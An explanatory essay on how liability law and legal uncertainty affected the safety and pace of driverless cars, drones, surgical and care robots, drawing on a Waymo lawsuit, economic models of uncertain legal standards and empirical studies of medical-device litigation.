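# Did legal uncertainty make robots and autonomous vehicles safer, or only slower?

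## What the law left open about robots that cause harm

Driverless cars, delivery drones, surgical robots and care robots do physical work close to people, and in each of them a computer either turns a person's commands into movement or controls the machine itself. A surgical robot moves instruments under a surgeon's direction. A care robot assists old or disabled people, or keeps them company. Companies began building all four before courts and legislatures had worked out how existing law applied to them. This legal uncertainty meant that developers often could not predict what the law would require or who would pay for harm. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether it pushed companies towards more careful engineering, held back useful machines, or sent developers to places with fewer rules.

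### A collision in San Francisco

Jenifer Hanki says she was cycling along a marked bicycle lane on Seventh Street in San Francisco shortly after noon on 16 February 2025 when a passenger in a driverless taxi opened a rear door into her path. The taxi, which belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had pulled over beside the lane to let out four passengers. The impact threw her against a second Waymo, which was crossing the lane to make another drop-off. Her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025), submitted this account to the court that June in *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1537* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still describes the events as alleged.

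The passenger who opened the door is the obvious person to sue, but Hanki says the passengers left the scene and Waymo took no steps to identify them. Waymo owned and ran the car, which had stopped at a kerb where signs prohibited stopping. It also developed the driving software and Safe Exit, a feature meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists, which Hanki says gave no warning. Hanki sued Waymo, Alphabet and thirty unnamed defendants whose names she could fill in later, but not Jaguar, whose name is on the car. Waymo was both the owner and the software supplier in this case, but where these are separate companies, each has a reason to blame the other.

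Whether an injured person can sue a robotaxi company may also depend on whether they have an account with it. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, Cowan (2026) reads Waymo's terms as requiring an injured account holder to go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, while a cyclist without an account can sue. Cowan is a lawyer for injured people and has an interest in such suits. In 2026 a California appeal court sent an injured rider's claims against Cruise, another robotaxi company, to arbitration under the terms in its app, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026). Arbitrators set no precedent, so the cases they decide don't clarify liability for the next developer.

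### The rules a court could apply

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence, the duty arises only if the injurer took less care than the law requires. A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A driverless car has no driver whose attention a court can examine, so Cowan advises lawyers to look at the company's conduct, such as how it supervised its remote-assistance systems or what it checked before it put the cars on the road. A company can be negligent in how it uses software even if the software worked as designed.

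Strict liability applies whether or not the injurer was careless. The usual example is product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. According to Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, a plaintiff can win without tracing the defect to an identifiable failure by the manufacturer.

Even under strict liability, though, courts must judge how good a product's design should have been when the alleged defect is in the design. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a wrongly calibrated sensor, and a court can compare the faulty unit with the specification. A design defect is present in every unit. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* defines it as one that creates an undue risk that a safety device or another design could reasonably have prevented.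 California has two tests for design defects, and failing either is enough. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would anticipate. It fails the risk-utility test if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits, given how grave and how likely the harm was and whether a better design was feasible. Hanki's lawyers pleaded the risk-utility test almost word for word.

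Neither the consumer-expectations test nor the risk-utility test gives an engineer a number to aim at. Few consumers have settled expectations about how a driverless taxi should behave beside a bicycle lane. The risk-utility test depends on whether the maker made a reasonable trade-off, which is close to the standard for negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces this shift toward negligence to 1998, when the American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, adopted a risk-utility framework for design defects in guidance that judges often follow as if it were law.

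Prior approval acts before any harm occurs, by requiring a developer to get official permission to sell or operate a machine. Waymo held a deployment permit from California's motor vehicle department and a passenger-service authority from the state's utilities commission. Hanki still sued, and her lawyers alleged that Waymo had misled the commission about its drop-offs. Federal car regulation rests mostly on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the safety standards. A vehicle that departs from those standards needs an exemption. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox obtained an exemption for its robotaxi in 2026, and that regulators opened an investigation into Tesla for deploying its Cybercab without going through that process.

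Under preemption, federal law displaces state rules or state lawsuits. Because most injury suits in the United States rest on state law, federal approval of a product can limit its maker's liability. In *Punishing Robots*, the economists Galasso and Luo (2019) give the example of high-risk medical devices. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts the makers of these devices from state liability claims under certain conditions. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have set up a similar arrangement for driverless cars, but it did not become law. A car company could therefore hold every permit it needed and still not know how a jury would judge its design.

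### Four things called legal uncertainty

People use the phrase "legal uncertainty" for four situations, and a developer would respond to each of them differently.

When liability is unclear, a company may legally sell or operate a machine without knowing who will pay if it hurts someone. This uncertainty affected driverless cars most. In December 2017 a Chevrolet Bolt driving itself in San Francisco, with a test driver aboard, abandoned a lane change and collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. Nilsson sued General Motors (GM), which owned Cruise, the software's developer. Police blamed Nilsson in their report, but his lawyer called GM "100% responsible". In Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith described two ways to decide whether such a car is defective. A court could ask whether a human would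 have handled the situation better, or compare the car with other automated cars of the time, a standard that rises as the technology improves. The Nilsson case might have shown which test a court would choose, but GM settled within months, according to The Star's *GM settles lawsuit with motorcyclist hit by self-driving car* (2018).

The uncertainty went beyond a lack of precedent. *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) describes accidents that arise from "design limitations", in which a robot meets a circumstance nobody foresaw. For example, a car's software may have no information that one stretch of road is unusually slippery. Product liability law does not treat that gap as a defect, so the maker may owe nothing even though it is best placed to close the gap. The law firm Skadden, writing from the industry's side, explains in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For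 Driverless* (2019) that in many states a maker generally escapes liability if it took reasonable care and its product matched the state of the art. Nobody had yet settled what that meant for a driverless car. Scholars still disagree. In The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, one article defends negligence as the main basis for governing advanced AI models, while another reports that many of its author's colleagues expect negligence and most kinds of defect to be infeasible to prove when an AI system's decisions are opaque.

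Guerra and colleagues recount that American courts established relatively early that airlines, not manufacturers, pay when an aircraft autopilot causes an accident. Manufacturers wrote careful disclaimers and fought claims instead of settling them, which built up precedents in their favour. Federal safety regulation and the pilot's duty to monitor the system now protect them further. Driverless cars have no pilot to monitor them, and GM settled the Nilsson case instead of fighting it. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that police and states were still working out how to penalise a car without a driver for breaking traffic law. Insurers were only beginning to replace standard policies that did not usually cover robots or self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

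A different problem arises when an activity is illegal without approval and there is no standard procedure for getting it. Delivery drones faced this problem most. A parcel drone is useful only if it can fly beyond its operator's sight, and for years American aviation rules allowed that only through case-by-case exceptions. Better engineering could support a company's application, but the company could not know in advance how much evidence would be enough.

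Rules can also be strict but clear, so that a company knows what it must show and roughly how long the review will take, and can budget for both. FDA review was the main requirement of this kind for surgical robots entering the American market, although liability was again unclear after sale, when patients, surgeons, hospitals and makers disputed the cause of an injury. Complaints about the law often treat strictness and uncertainty as one problem. The business scholar Michael Porter, quoted by Galasso and Luo, wrote in 1990 that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Lower damages would make liability less extreme, while a precise standard would reduce the uncertainty even if it were demanding.

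The main pressure specific to care robots was ethical criticism, which had no legal force. Critics asked whether a machine should stand in for human company, or whether a robot pet deceives a person with dementia. No court could award damages on those grounds alone, though such criticism can still change a design or put off a buyer. Official bodies also issue statements without legal force. In 2017, for example, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution that recommended studying a legal status for autonomous robots, "electronic personhood".

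The match between technologies and pressures is a rough one. Driverless-car companies needed permits as well, and drone operators worried about lawsuits.

### What counts as safer, and as slower

"Safer" has two meanings that can conflict. It can mean less harm per use, such as fewer injuries per mile, flight or operation. It can also mean less total harm, including harm done by whatever the machine would replace, such as a human driver or a conventional operation.

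As a hypothetical example, suppose that people in a city travel 100 million miles a year by car and that human drivers injure four people per million miles, or 400 a year. If a robotaxi that injures two people per million miles takes over 10 million of those miles, the yearly total falls to 380. Now suppose the company spends one more year on engineering before launch and cuts its rate to one. The yearly total after launch is 370, but 20 more people were injured during the year of waiting. The better car prevents 10 more injuries a year than the first version, so it needs two years of service to make up for the delay. If the company could have made the same improvements within a year of launching, the delay led to 20 more injuries without making the car any safer afterward.

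The calculation also depends on what people would have done otherwise. Cheap robotaxis may draw passengers from trains or prompt trips that nobody would otherwise have made, so total harm can rise even as harm per mile falls. Guerra and colleagues expect that encouraging the move to robots would reduce accident costs dramatically. They may prove right about cars, but they assume that the machine is already better than the person it replaces, and nobody has established that early in a technology's life.

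"Slower" means later than the technology allowed. A missed launch date is poor evidence of such delay, because engineers underestimate hard problems and companies announce dates to attract investors. Whether a car was late also depends on how safe it had to be. A car that was ready in 2018 by the standard of an average human driver might not have been ready by the standard of a very careful one, and someone who prefers the higher standard will call the extra years prudence rather than delay.

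### The missing comparison

Judging whether legal uncertainty made robots safer or only slower requires a comparison with something that did not happen. Lawyers face the same problem on a smaller scale in single accidents. Stephen Zoepf, who then directed an automotive research centre at Stanford, suggested in Popular Science that people ask what would have happened if a human had been driving. That is difficult to answer in Hanki's case, because human taxi drivers also stop beside bicycle lanes, their passengers also open doors without looking, and a driver might or might not have shouted a warning.

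No one can observe how a whole industry would have developed with the same engineers, sensors and money if those engineers had known what the law would require. The existing records are also lopsided, because regulators count crashes and permits, while a project that a company's lawyers stopped in its first month usually leaves no public trace.

Economists get around this, where they can, with difference-in-differences. They take a group that a legal change affected and a similar group that it did not, measure how much each changed, and subtract:

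effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

Comparing two groups under different legal rules gives a sound answer only if the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Such pairs are rare in robotics because there are few developers, they watch the same lawsuits, and they choose where to operate. A state with light rules may attract companies that were already closer to launch. In 2019, Galasso and Luo reviewed only a handful of larger statistical studies, which covered manufacturing firms and medical technology. Applying those results to driverless cars or drones requires further argument. A 1991 volume edited by Peter Huber and Robert Litan gathered experts on five industries where liability seemed likely to matter most. The experts agreed that the data were poor but came nowhere near a consensus on anything else.

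### Four answers

There are four possible answers. The first is that the law made robots safer, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and one that is unsure what standard it must meet may take extra care. The second is that the law slowed robots down, because fear of liability led companies to drop or postpone products, including some that would have reduced harm. The third is that developers moved their tests or sales to jurisdictions with fewer requirements, so the uncertainty changed the location of the risks more than their size. The fourth is that the law made little difference. Brookings' *Products liability and driverless cars* supports part of this view, arguing that existing tort and contract law was, with a few narrow exceptions, very well equipped to handle the new vehicles. Brookings also expected fully self-driving cars to be many years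 from widespread use, which would mean that the technology was holding developers back, rather than the courts.

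## How a firm responds to a legal standard it cannot predict

Economic theory shows what each of these four answers depends on, but not which is right. The simplest case is a negligence rule that everyone understands. If courts require the level of care that minimizes the combined cost of accidents and precautions, a company does best by meeting that requirement exactly, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). It would gain nothing by spending more, because it is already free of liability, and if it spent less it would have to pay for the accidents it caused.

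*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) analyses how a firm behaves when it cannot predict how much care a court will require. Extra care makes an accident less likely and, if one happens anyway, also makes the court less likely to hold the firm liable. Whether the firm takes too much care or too little depends largely on how much its care affects the verdict.

### A worked example

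Suppose a company plans to launch a robot, and an accident would cause $100 million in harm (all figures here are invented). Low care costs the company nothing and leaves a 10% risk of an accident. Medium care costs $2 million and cuts the risk to 6%. High care costs $5 million and cuts it to 5%. The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm, which comes to $10 million for low care, $8 million for medium care and $10 million for high care, so medium care is best.

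The company considers its own spending on care plus the damages it expects to pay. Under a clear standard set at medium care, it pays for every accident if it took low care and for none otherwise. Under care-sensitive verdicts, courts hold it liable after 90% of accidents if it took low care, 60% if medium and 5% if high. Under scattered verdicts, the figures are 35%, 30% and 25%.

| Level of care | Company's cost, clear standard | Company's cost, care-sensitive verdicts | Company's cost, scattered verdicts |
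|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| High | 5 | 5.25 | 6.25 |

The company chooses medium care under the clear standard and high care under care-sensitive verdicts. Moving from medium to high care costs 3 and prevents only 1 of expected harm, which is wasteful for society, but it cuts the company's expected damages from 3.6 to 0.25. Only 0.6 of that 3.35 saving comes from having fewer accidents. The other 2.75 comes from winning cases the company would otherwise have lost, and the victims bear that cost instead.

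When verdicts vary widely, the company chooses low care. Medium care would cost 2 and reduce expected harm by 4, but it would reduce the company's expected damages by only 1.7. The reduction in damages is small because the company usually escapes paying whatever it does, and better engineering hardly improves its chances in court.

### The general condition

The mathematics appears in Calfee and Craswell (1985), *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. Let x be the amount of risk that a company takes, so that a higher x means less care. The company gains B(x) from taking that risk, for instance by spending less on testing, and imposes an expected harm of L(x) on other people. F(x) is the probability that a court finds x too high and makes the company pay for the whole harm. The company therefore maximises

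B(x) − F(x)L(x)

while society does best at x*, the level that maximises B(x) − L(x). At x*, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which L and F rise with x. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for. The part after it is the cost to the company of a higher chance of losing in court. If the whole expression is positive, the company takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the company is too cautious.

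Calfee and Craswell show that courts' mistakes need not cancel out. Even when the possible standards are spread evenly around the best level of care, a company may well take too much. It is most likely to take too little when the best level of care would remove almost all the risk, because the expected harm that remains is then small, and the company saves little by avoiding liability for it. A risk-averse company will be more cautious. Shavell's survey covers a related case, in which the standard is known but the court misjudges how careful the company was. Companies then also take extra care, provided the errors are concentrated enough for a modest safety margin to help.

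Overcaution also depends on how courts calculate damages. A company that falls just short of the standard may have to pay for the whole accident, even though complying would not have removed all the risk. If it paid only for the harm added by its shortfall, a small shortfall would cost it almost nothing, and uncertainty could only reduce care. Calfee and Craswell note that courts can apply this narrower measure when they know what harm would have occurred anyway. Courts sometimes award full damages when better precautions would only have changed the odds of an accident, as would be true of most robot accidents.

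This makes it hard to say whether damages are too high or too low. Economists have traditionally recommended raising them to make up for the cases in which injurers escape liability. In the worked example, that helps when verdicts are scattered, because raising damages from 100 to 120 per accident would bring the company up to medium care. When verdicts are care-sensitive, higher damages would only strengthen the company's preference for high care, and damages would have to fall, to 80 for example, to bring it back to medium. A cap on damages could therefore correct wasteful caution where verdicts are care-sensitive but encourage carelessness where they are scattered.

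Which pattern robot developers face is an empirical question, and the answer probably changes as a technology matures. If a jury cannot follow how a machine's software reached a decision, the developer's care may have little influence on the verdict, as in the scattered case. Once several companies have similar machines on the road, a court can compare their precautions, and verdicts may depend more on care. Even then, courts can check whether a car had a particular sensor more easily than whether its engineers searched hard enough for rare situations. Shavell points out that a negligence rule gives companies no reason to take precautions that courts cannot see, whereas strict liability does.

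### Whether to launch at all

Suppose the company expects a gross profit of 5.2 before paying for care and damages. Under the clear standard, it launches with medium care and keeps 3.2. With care-sensitive verdicts, its cheapest option costs 5.25, so it stays out of the market. With scattered verdicts, it launches with low care and keeps 1.7.

If courts in one state are sensitive to care and courts in another give scattered rulings, the company has a reason to move to the second state. The expected harm there would be 10, compared with 6 if it had launched at home under a clear standard. This could happen even if the two states had identical negligence laws and differed only in how their courts applied them. Depending on its profits and alternatives, the same uncertainty can lead a company to stay and take more care, keep its product off the market, or move.

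Society does not necessarily lose anything when a company stays out of the market. Even with medium care, the robot's total cost is 8, including 6 for the harm that remains, which exceeds the gross profit of 5.2. The company still launches under the clear standard because a company that meets a negligence standard does not pay for the remaining harm. Shavell describes this as a general weakness of negligence, which leads to too much of a risky activity even when everyone conducts it carefully. Strict liability would make the company pay for that harm, so it would stay out. Whether society would lose from its absence depends on benefits not included in its profit, such as the robot's value to customers beyond the price they pay, or the avoidance of injuries that the older way of doing the job would have caused.

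Uncertainty can also reduce profits without much changing how careful a company is. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), a summary of their research on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov consider regulators who pursue serious violations more often than slight ones. A company gets no reward if it turns out to have far exceeded the standard, but is more likely to be penalised if it turns out to have fallen far short, so a wider range of possible outcomes leaves it worse off. That may explain why three quarters of the 2,580 businesses in one survey said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning.

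Baker and Raskolnikov reach the opposite conclusion about prior approval from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator refuses doubtful requests, so a company with a middling case would be refused if the law were clear. Greater uncertainty gives the company some chance that the regulator will find its request plainly acceptable. This result is about the company's profits, not about when it will build the machine.

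### Waiting for a ruling

A company that expects a court or legislature to settle the rule soon can postpone its decision. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory today is worth $300 on average, so it looks worthwhile by a conventional calculation. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86.

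The future price in this example could also stand for a legal ruling that determines how much a machine will earn. If the company builds today, it gains $800 after good news and loses $200 after bad news. Waiting reduces the gain to about $773 in today's money but avoids the loss. The company can therefore prefer to wait even if it neither fears risk nor expects an unfavourable ruling. The factory is worth $1,100 on average, but building it at once makes sense only if it costs less than $642. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports other simulations in which it could be best to wait until a project's benefits were twice its cost.

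Waiting has this value only if the company cannot recover its money after building and can still build later. Much of what a robot developer spends on testing one design would be hard to recover if the law became unfavorable to that design. Delay can lose the company money if a competitor might take the market first or a patent is about to expire. There must also be some chance of learning more by waiting. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that an unresolved event temporarily raises the return to waiting, which implies that investment pauses and then recovers. A law that will stay vague for decades gives a company little reason to wait, though it may discourage the company for other reasons.

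Courts usually rule on robots after an accident involving a machine already launched, so if every developer waits for another company's case to clarify the law, no case will arise. A case may also end without a ruling, as Nilsson's did when GM settled.

Legal uncertainty can lead companies to delay safety equipment as well as products. Dorsey's *Waiting on the Courts* (2017) found that American coal plants less likely to have to comply with a disputed pollution rule invested in fewer expensive controls, and that many switched to them after a court enforced the rule. Other evidence from environmental policy is mixed. *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026) found larger falls in investment and research at firms more exposed to climate change, whereas Wang found that firms facing such uncertainty adopted technology to reduce pollution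 instead of waiting. Legal clarity does not always benefit the public. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2025) estimated that settling doubts about an American air-toxics rule early would have raised electricity generators' profits by $1.39 billion, but also raised pollution costs by $0.65 billion to $1.78 billion.

### Companies that could go bankrupt

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000, for whom a liability of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on safety. Damages for an injury like Jenifer Hanki's would not bring a subsidiary of Alphabet close to this limit, but damages for a single fatal crash could exceed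 everything a small drone company owns.

Suppose the company in the worked example has only 30 to lose. With care-sensitive verdicts, its expected costs fall to 2.7 for low care, 3.08 for medium care and about 5.08 for high care. The courts that made a wealthy company overcautious, and kept it out of the market, now allow a poorer one to launch with low care. Strict liability fails as well, since low care costs the company 3 and medium care 3.8. The clear negligence standard still works, because low care costs 3 and medium care only 2. Shavell explains that proper care frees a company from liability entirely under negligence, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Even the clear standard fails once the company has less than 20 to lose. (These figures ignore the fact that money spent on care is no longer there to pay victims.)

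Such a company also has less reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses the injurer could never have paid. Lawmakers can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that these requirements may keep out companies that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can observe a company's precautions; otherwise, it tends to weaken the company's incentive to take them.

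*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, points out that a single ruling can raise the required level of care for all of an insurer's customers at once. This makes unpredictable law harder to insure against than ordinary accidents, which happen to different customers at different times, so an insurer can rely on averages. Widely recognised technical standards reduce the risk because they give courts something to refer to. In the United States, though, certification against a standard will almost never decide a negligence case on its own. Courts still weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented, so a certified company can better predict what the law requires but can't be certain.

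### Which technologies a company develops

Liability also affects which machines companies try to invent. Galasso and Luo model a company that sells a current technology, O, and can do research on a new one, N. For each technology, b is the expected profit before liability costs and r is the probability that the product injures someone. H is the expected liability cost after an injury. It combines the chance of a lawsuit with the cost of facing one, including staff time and damage to the company's reputation, so it is above zero even for a fully insured company.

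Each technology therefore earns b − rH. The company chooses its innovation effort, x, which is also the probability that the research succeeds, and the research costs x²/2. An extra unit of effort brings in the difference between what the new technology earns and what the old one earns, and it costs x. The company stops when the two are equal:

x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

Here x* is the company's most profitable level of effort, not the x* of the earlier model. Suppose the new technology would earn 0.2 more than the old one before liability, and the old one injures someone with probability 0.10. If the new one is safer, with a probability of 0.05, doubling H from 1 to 2 raises x* from 0.25 to 0.30. If it is riskier, with a probability of 0.15, the same change lowers x* from 0.15 to 0.10, and the company gives up the research once H reaches 4. Higher liability therefore encourages research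 into technologies safer than the company's current one and discourages research into riskier ones. It is most likely to end projects that promise only a small increase in profit, while very profitable ones will usually go ahead.

A company compares a new product's risks with those it already pays for. A start-up that sells nothing has no current profit or liability, so its effort is bN − rNH. Higher liability can then only discourage it, even if its driverless car would replace much more dangerous human drivers, because the start-up never paid for those drivers' crashes. A taxi operator that does pay for them has a reason to want the safer car. Galasso and Luo note that users who face liability will demand safer designs, so the start-up's customers may restore some of the missing incentive.

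H measures the level of liability, not how unpredictable it is. If H is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the formula gives the same effort as if H were certain to be 2. Unpredictability changes the result only if the model also includes something else, such as an opportunity to wait, a risk of bankruptcy or a dislike of risk. Galasso and Luo argue separately that reducing uncertainty generally increases research spending, and that federal safety rules with preemption would reduce uncertainty considerably. They add that regulators might set those rules before they knew enough about the technology, and that rules that were hard to change could steer innovation in the wrong direction. Studies that compare companies facing higher and lower expected damages are mainly evidence about H. A fall in innovation when damages rise would not show that clearer law would have reversed the fall.

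## The case that the threat of lawsuits makes machines safer

People who think lawsuits improve safety argue that the prospect of paying for injuries gives a company that builds robots a reason to use what it knows about them. The company knows more about its robots than anyone else, because its engineers have the test results and the list of faults they decided not to fix. A regulator or a customer cannot demand a repair for a fault that only the maker has noticed.

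Liability may also give companies a reason to study their machines' risks, which they might otherwise avoid because the research costs money and the results may hurt sales. Horvath (2026), in *Medical Device Dangers*, argues that lawsuits by injured patients can push device makers to do this research and publish the results. Horvath analyzed American cases and found that courts had sharply limited these makers' liability over the past 25 years, which in Horvath's view leaves patients and doctors with too little information when they choose devices.

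Some safety features are also hard to sell. *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) gives the example of software that stops staff from using a medical machine until it has passed a series of checks. The software makes malfunctions less likely, but it can slow a clinic down, so clinicians may not pay much extra for it. A maker that is liable for malfunctions has another reason to install it.

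### The trial lawyers' argument

The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. The association sees no need to change the law in the short term, because courts have coped with new machines before, but thinks strict liability might eventually be the most efficient system. It argues that makers would then have an incentive to build the safest cars they could, and that people would not have to pay for collisions they could not prevent. The association represents lawyers who sue for injured people, and strict liability would make their cases easier to win because they would not have to prove carelessness.

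The association relies on historical examples. In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan killed a worker, Robert Williams, and a jury later awarded his family $10 million in their suit against the robot's manufacturer. Courts held the makers and operators of automatic lifts to the highest duty of care, which the association believes is part of the reason lifts are safe today. It also gives lawsuits some credit for electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids and became standard on new American cars in 2012. But federal regulators had required the system by then, so it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

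Other examples on the list fit the argument less well. The association itself says that courts often cleared the makers of industrial robots on the grounds that workers had ignored or switched off safety devices, and that the makers of aircraft autopilots mostly escaped liability too. A larger problem is that the list has no comparison group of similar machines whose makers faced no threat of lawsuits. Research on medical devices comes closer to providing one.

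### Device makers in court

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar lawsuits. The 37 mass litigations contained 215,483 individual cases. The economists measured new products by applications to the FDA, which they sorted into more than 2,000 narrow categories. They then used a difference-in-differences method to compare categories with and without litigation.

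In the categories that faced litigation at some point, a firm had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device in a year when no case was running. That chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%, during litigation, which typically lasted about seven years. Other firms that sold the same type of device also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was half as large. There was no decline in neighbouring categories, and the sued firms' applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

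Patenting did not fall, and may have risen. While cases were under way, firms became more likely to file patents related to safety, and these made up a larger share of their research. Galasso and Luo identified these patents by words such as "reliable" or "failure" in the title or summary. Companies apparently kept inventing, with more attention to safety, but held back the products.

The devices that firms did release during litigation later drew fewer adverse event reports (reports to the FDA that a device had malfunctioned or may have contributed to harm). Reports of injuries and deaths also fell, and both declines were larger for devices introduced after the litigation. The economists had no figures on how often doctors used each device, so reports might have fallen because hospitals bought less from a company in the news. But injuries and deaths also fell as a share of all reports, which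 lower sales alone would not explain. Firms reporting more minor faults would not explain it either, because total reports would then have risen. The devices probably were safer, unless doctors had stopped using them on their sickest patients.

It is less clear that the lawsuits were the reason. Galasso and Luo checked their result on new products using two changes in regulation. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let some companies file summary reports of adverse events, 5.8 million in all, which it kept out of its public database. Lawyers search that database for possible cases, and the hidden reports did not make litigation more likely, so companies with similar safety problems could face different risks of a lawsuit. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were exempt from many state claims, and litigation over them declined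 compared with other high-risk devices. In both comparisons, litigation reduced new products by more than the original estimate.

Galasso and Luo did not apply these checks to their safety results. A firm whose implants were injuring people might have improved them even if nobody had sued. The study is therefore stronger evidence that lawsuits hold back new products than that they make products safer.

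It also suggests that lawsuits can delay patients' access to safer products. The number of new products fell soon after litigation began and stayed low until it ended, whether the cases took three years or ten. If companies had only needed time for redesign, products should have started to reappear during the longer cases. A plaintiff can sometimes use a redesign as evidence that the original product was defective, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing a product during a case. Companies clearly lost only about 8% of the litigations, and the slowdown was not significantly worse in those. Much of the slowdown thus seems to come from having an open case, whatever the eventual result.

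### Devices released from federal review

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effect of liability by looking at types of medical device that lost their protection from lawsuits when the FDA moved them to a lower risk class. Makers of devices in the highest class must usually run clinical trials before sale. Makers of moderate-risk devices must show that a device is similar to one already on the market, a process that cost $24 million on average and delayed sales by ten months. Makers of the lowest-risk devices mostly just register with the agency.

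The FDA moved many device types from the moderate-risk class to the lowest class in 1996 and 1998. Their makers no longer needed prior approval, but they lost a defense against state lawsuits. Courts had generally held that FDA clearance preempted such lawsuits over moderate-risk devices, and devices in the lowest class had no clearance.

Rogers compared the released device types with similar types that stayed in their class. Serious adverse events fell in the released group relative to the others, and the share of patents that mentioned safety rose by about 5 percentage points from a base of 6.5%. The size of the improvement is unreliable, however. In his preferred comparison, deaths fell by 0.43 a year for each device type, more than the 0.26 a year recorded before the change. This is possible because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, which raised the counts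 in both groups. The direction is more reliable, because reports from hospitals and other sources outside the industry also fell, as did reports per medical procedure for the device types that Rogers could link to procedures.

Rogers gives two reasons to credit liability for the devices' improved safety after release, rather than stronger competition or the freedom to improve a design without asking permission. First, the improvement was greatest among large firms, which have more assets to lose in court. That fits Shavell's point that damages cannot deter a company beyond what it can pay. Second, safety hardly changed after a similar release in 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 device types to the lowest class. Most of them already had no protection from lawsuits, so their makers' liability hardly changed either. If competition or freedom from review had caused the earlier improvement,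 safety should have improved in 2015 too.

This makes liability a plausible but uncertain explanation. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, such as how much an accident with one product could hurt sales of their others. The comparison by size covered only publicly traded companies, so even its "small" firms were not typical start-ups. The date of the first releases is also a problem for Rogers's explanation, because the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* cast doubt on whether clearance of a moderate-risk device blocked lawsuits at all. The released devices may have had less protection to lose than the explanation requires.

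In a revision of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) draws a more limited conclusion. Severe adverse events did not increase after deregulation, and they fell for mature technologies and in settings where liability was higher. He now credits both liability and the safety standards that apply after a device goes on sale.

### Before anyone sues

Companies that have never faced a major lawsuit may still change their plans because they expect one. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared liability costs with research spending at American manufacturers. Higher liability costs were associated with more research up to moderate levels, and with less research at very high levels. At the average level of cost, liability raised research intensity by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on production methods, as one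 would expect if companies were redesigning products to prevent injuries. But the data came from large firms in the early 1980s, and the study compared different firms. An industry that invents a great deal may also sell riskier products, in which case research and liability costs would rise together even if neither caused the other.

Malpractice law allows a better comparison, because states changed it at different times. Some capped the damages patients could win from doctors for harms such as pain and suffering. In a study covering 1985 to 2005, Galasso and Luo found that a cap reduced medical device patenting in a state by 15% on average. Patenting fell most in the medical fields where patients were most likely to make a claim. They argue that doctors with less to fear from lawsuits had less reason to buy equipment that helped them avoid accidents, such as monitoring devices.

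The finding fits Galasso and Luo's argument that users who face liability will demand safer designs. The caps may have harmed patients less than one would expect from a 15% drop in patenting, since patenting of the highest-quality inventions did not fall. The study also counted patents and did not measure injuries.

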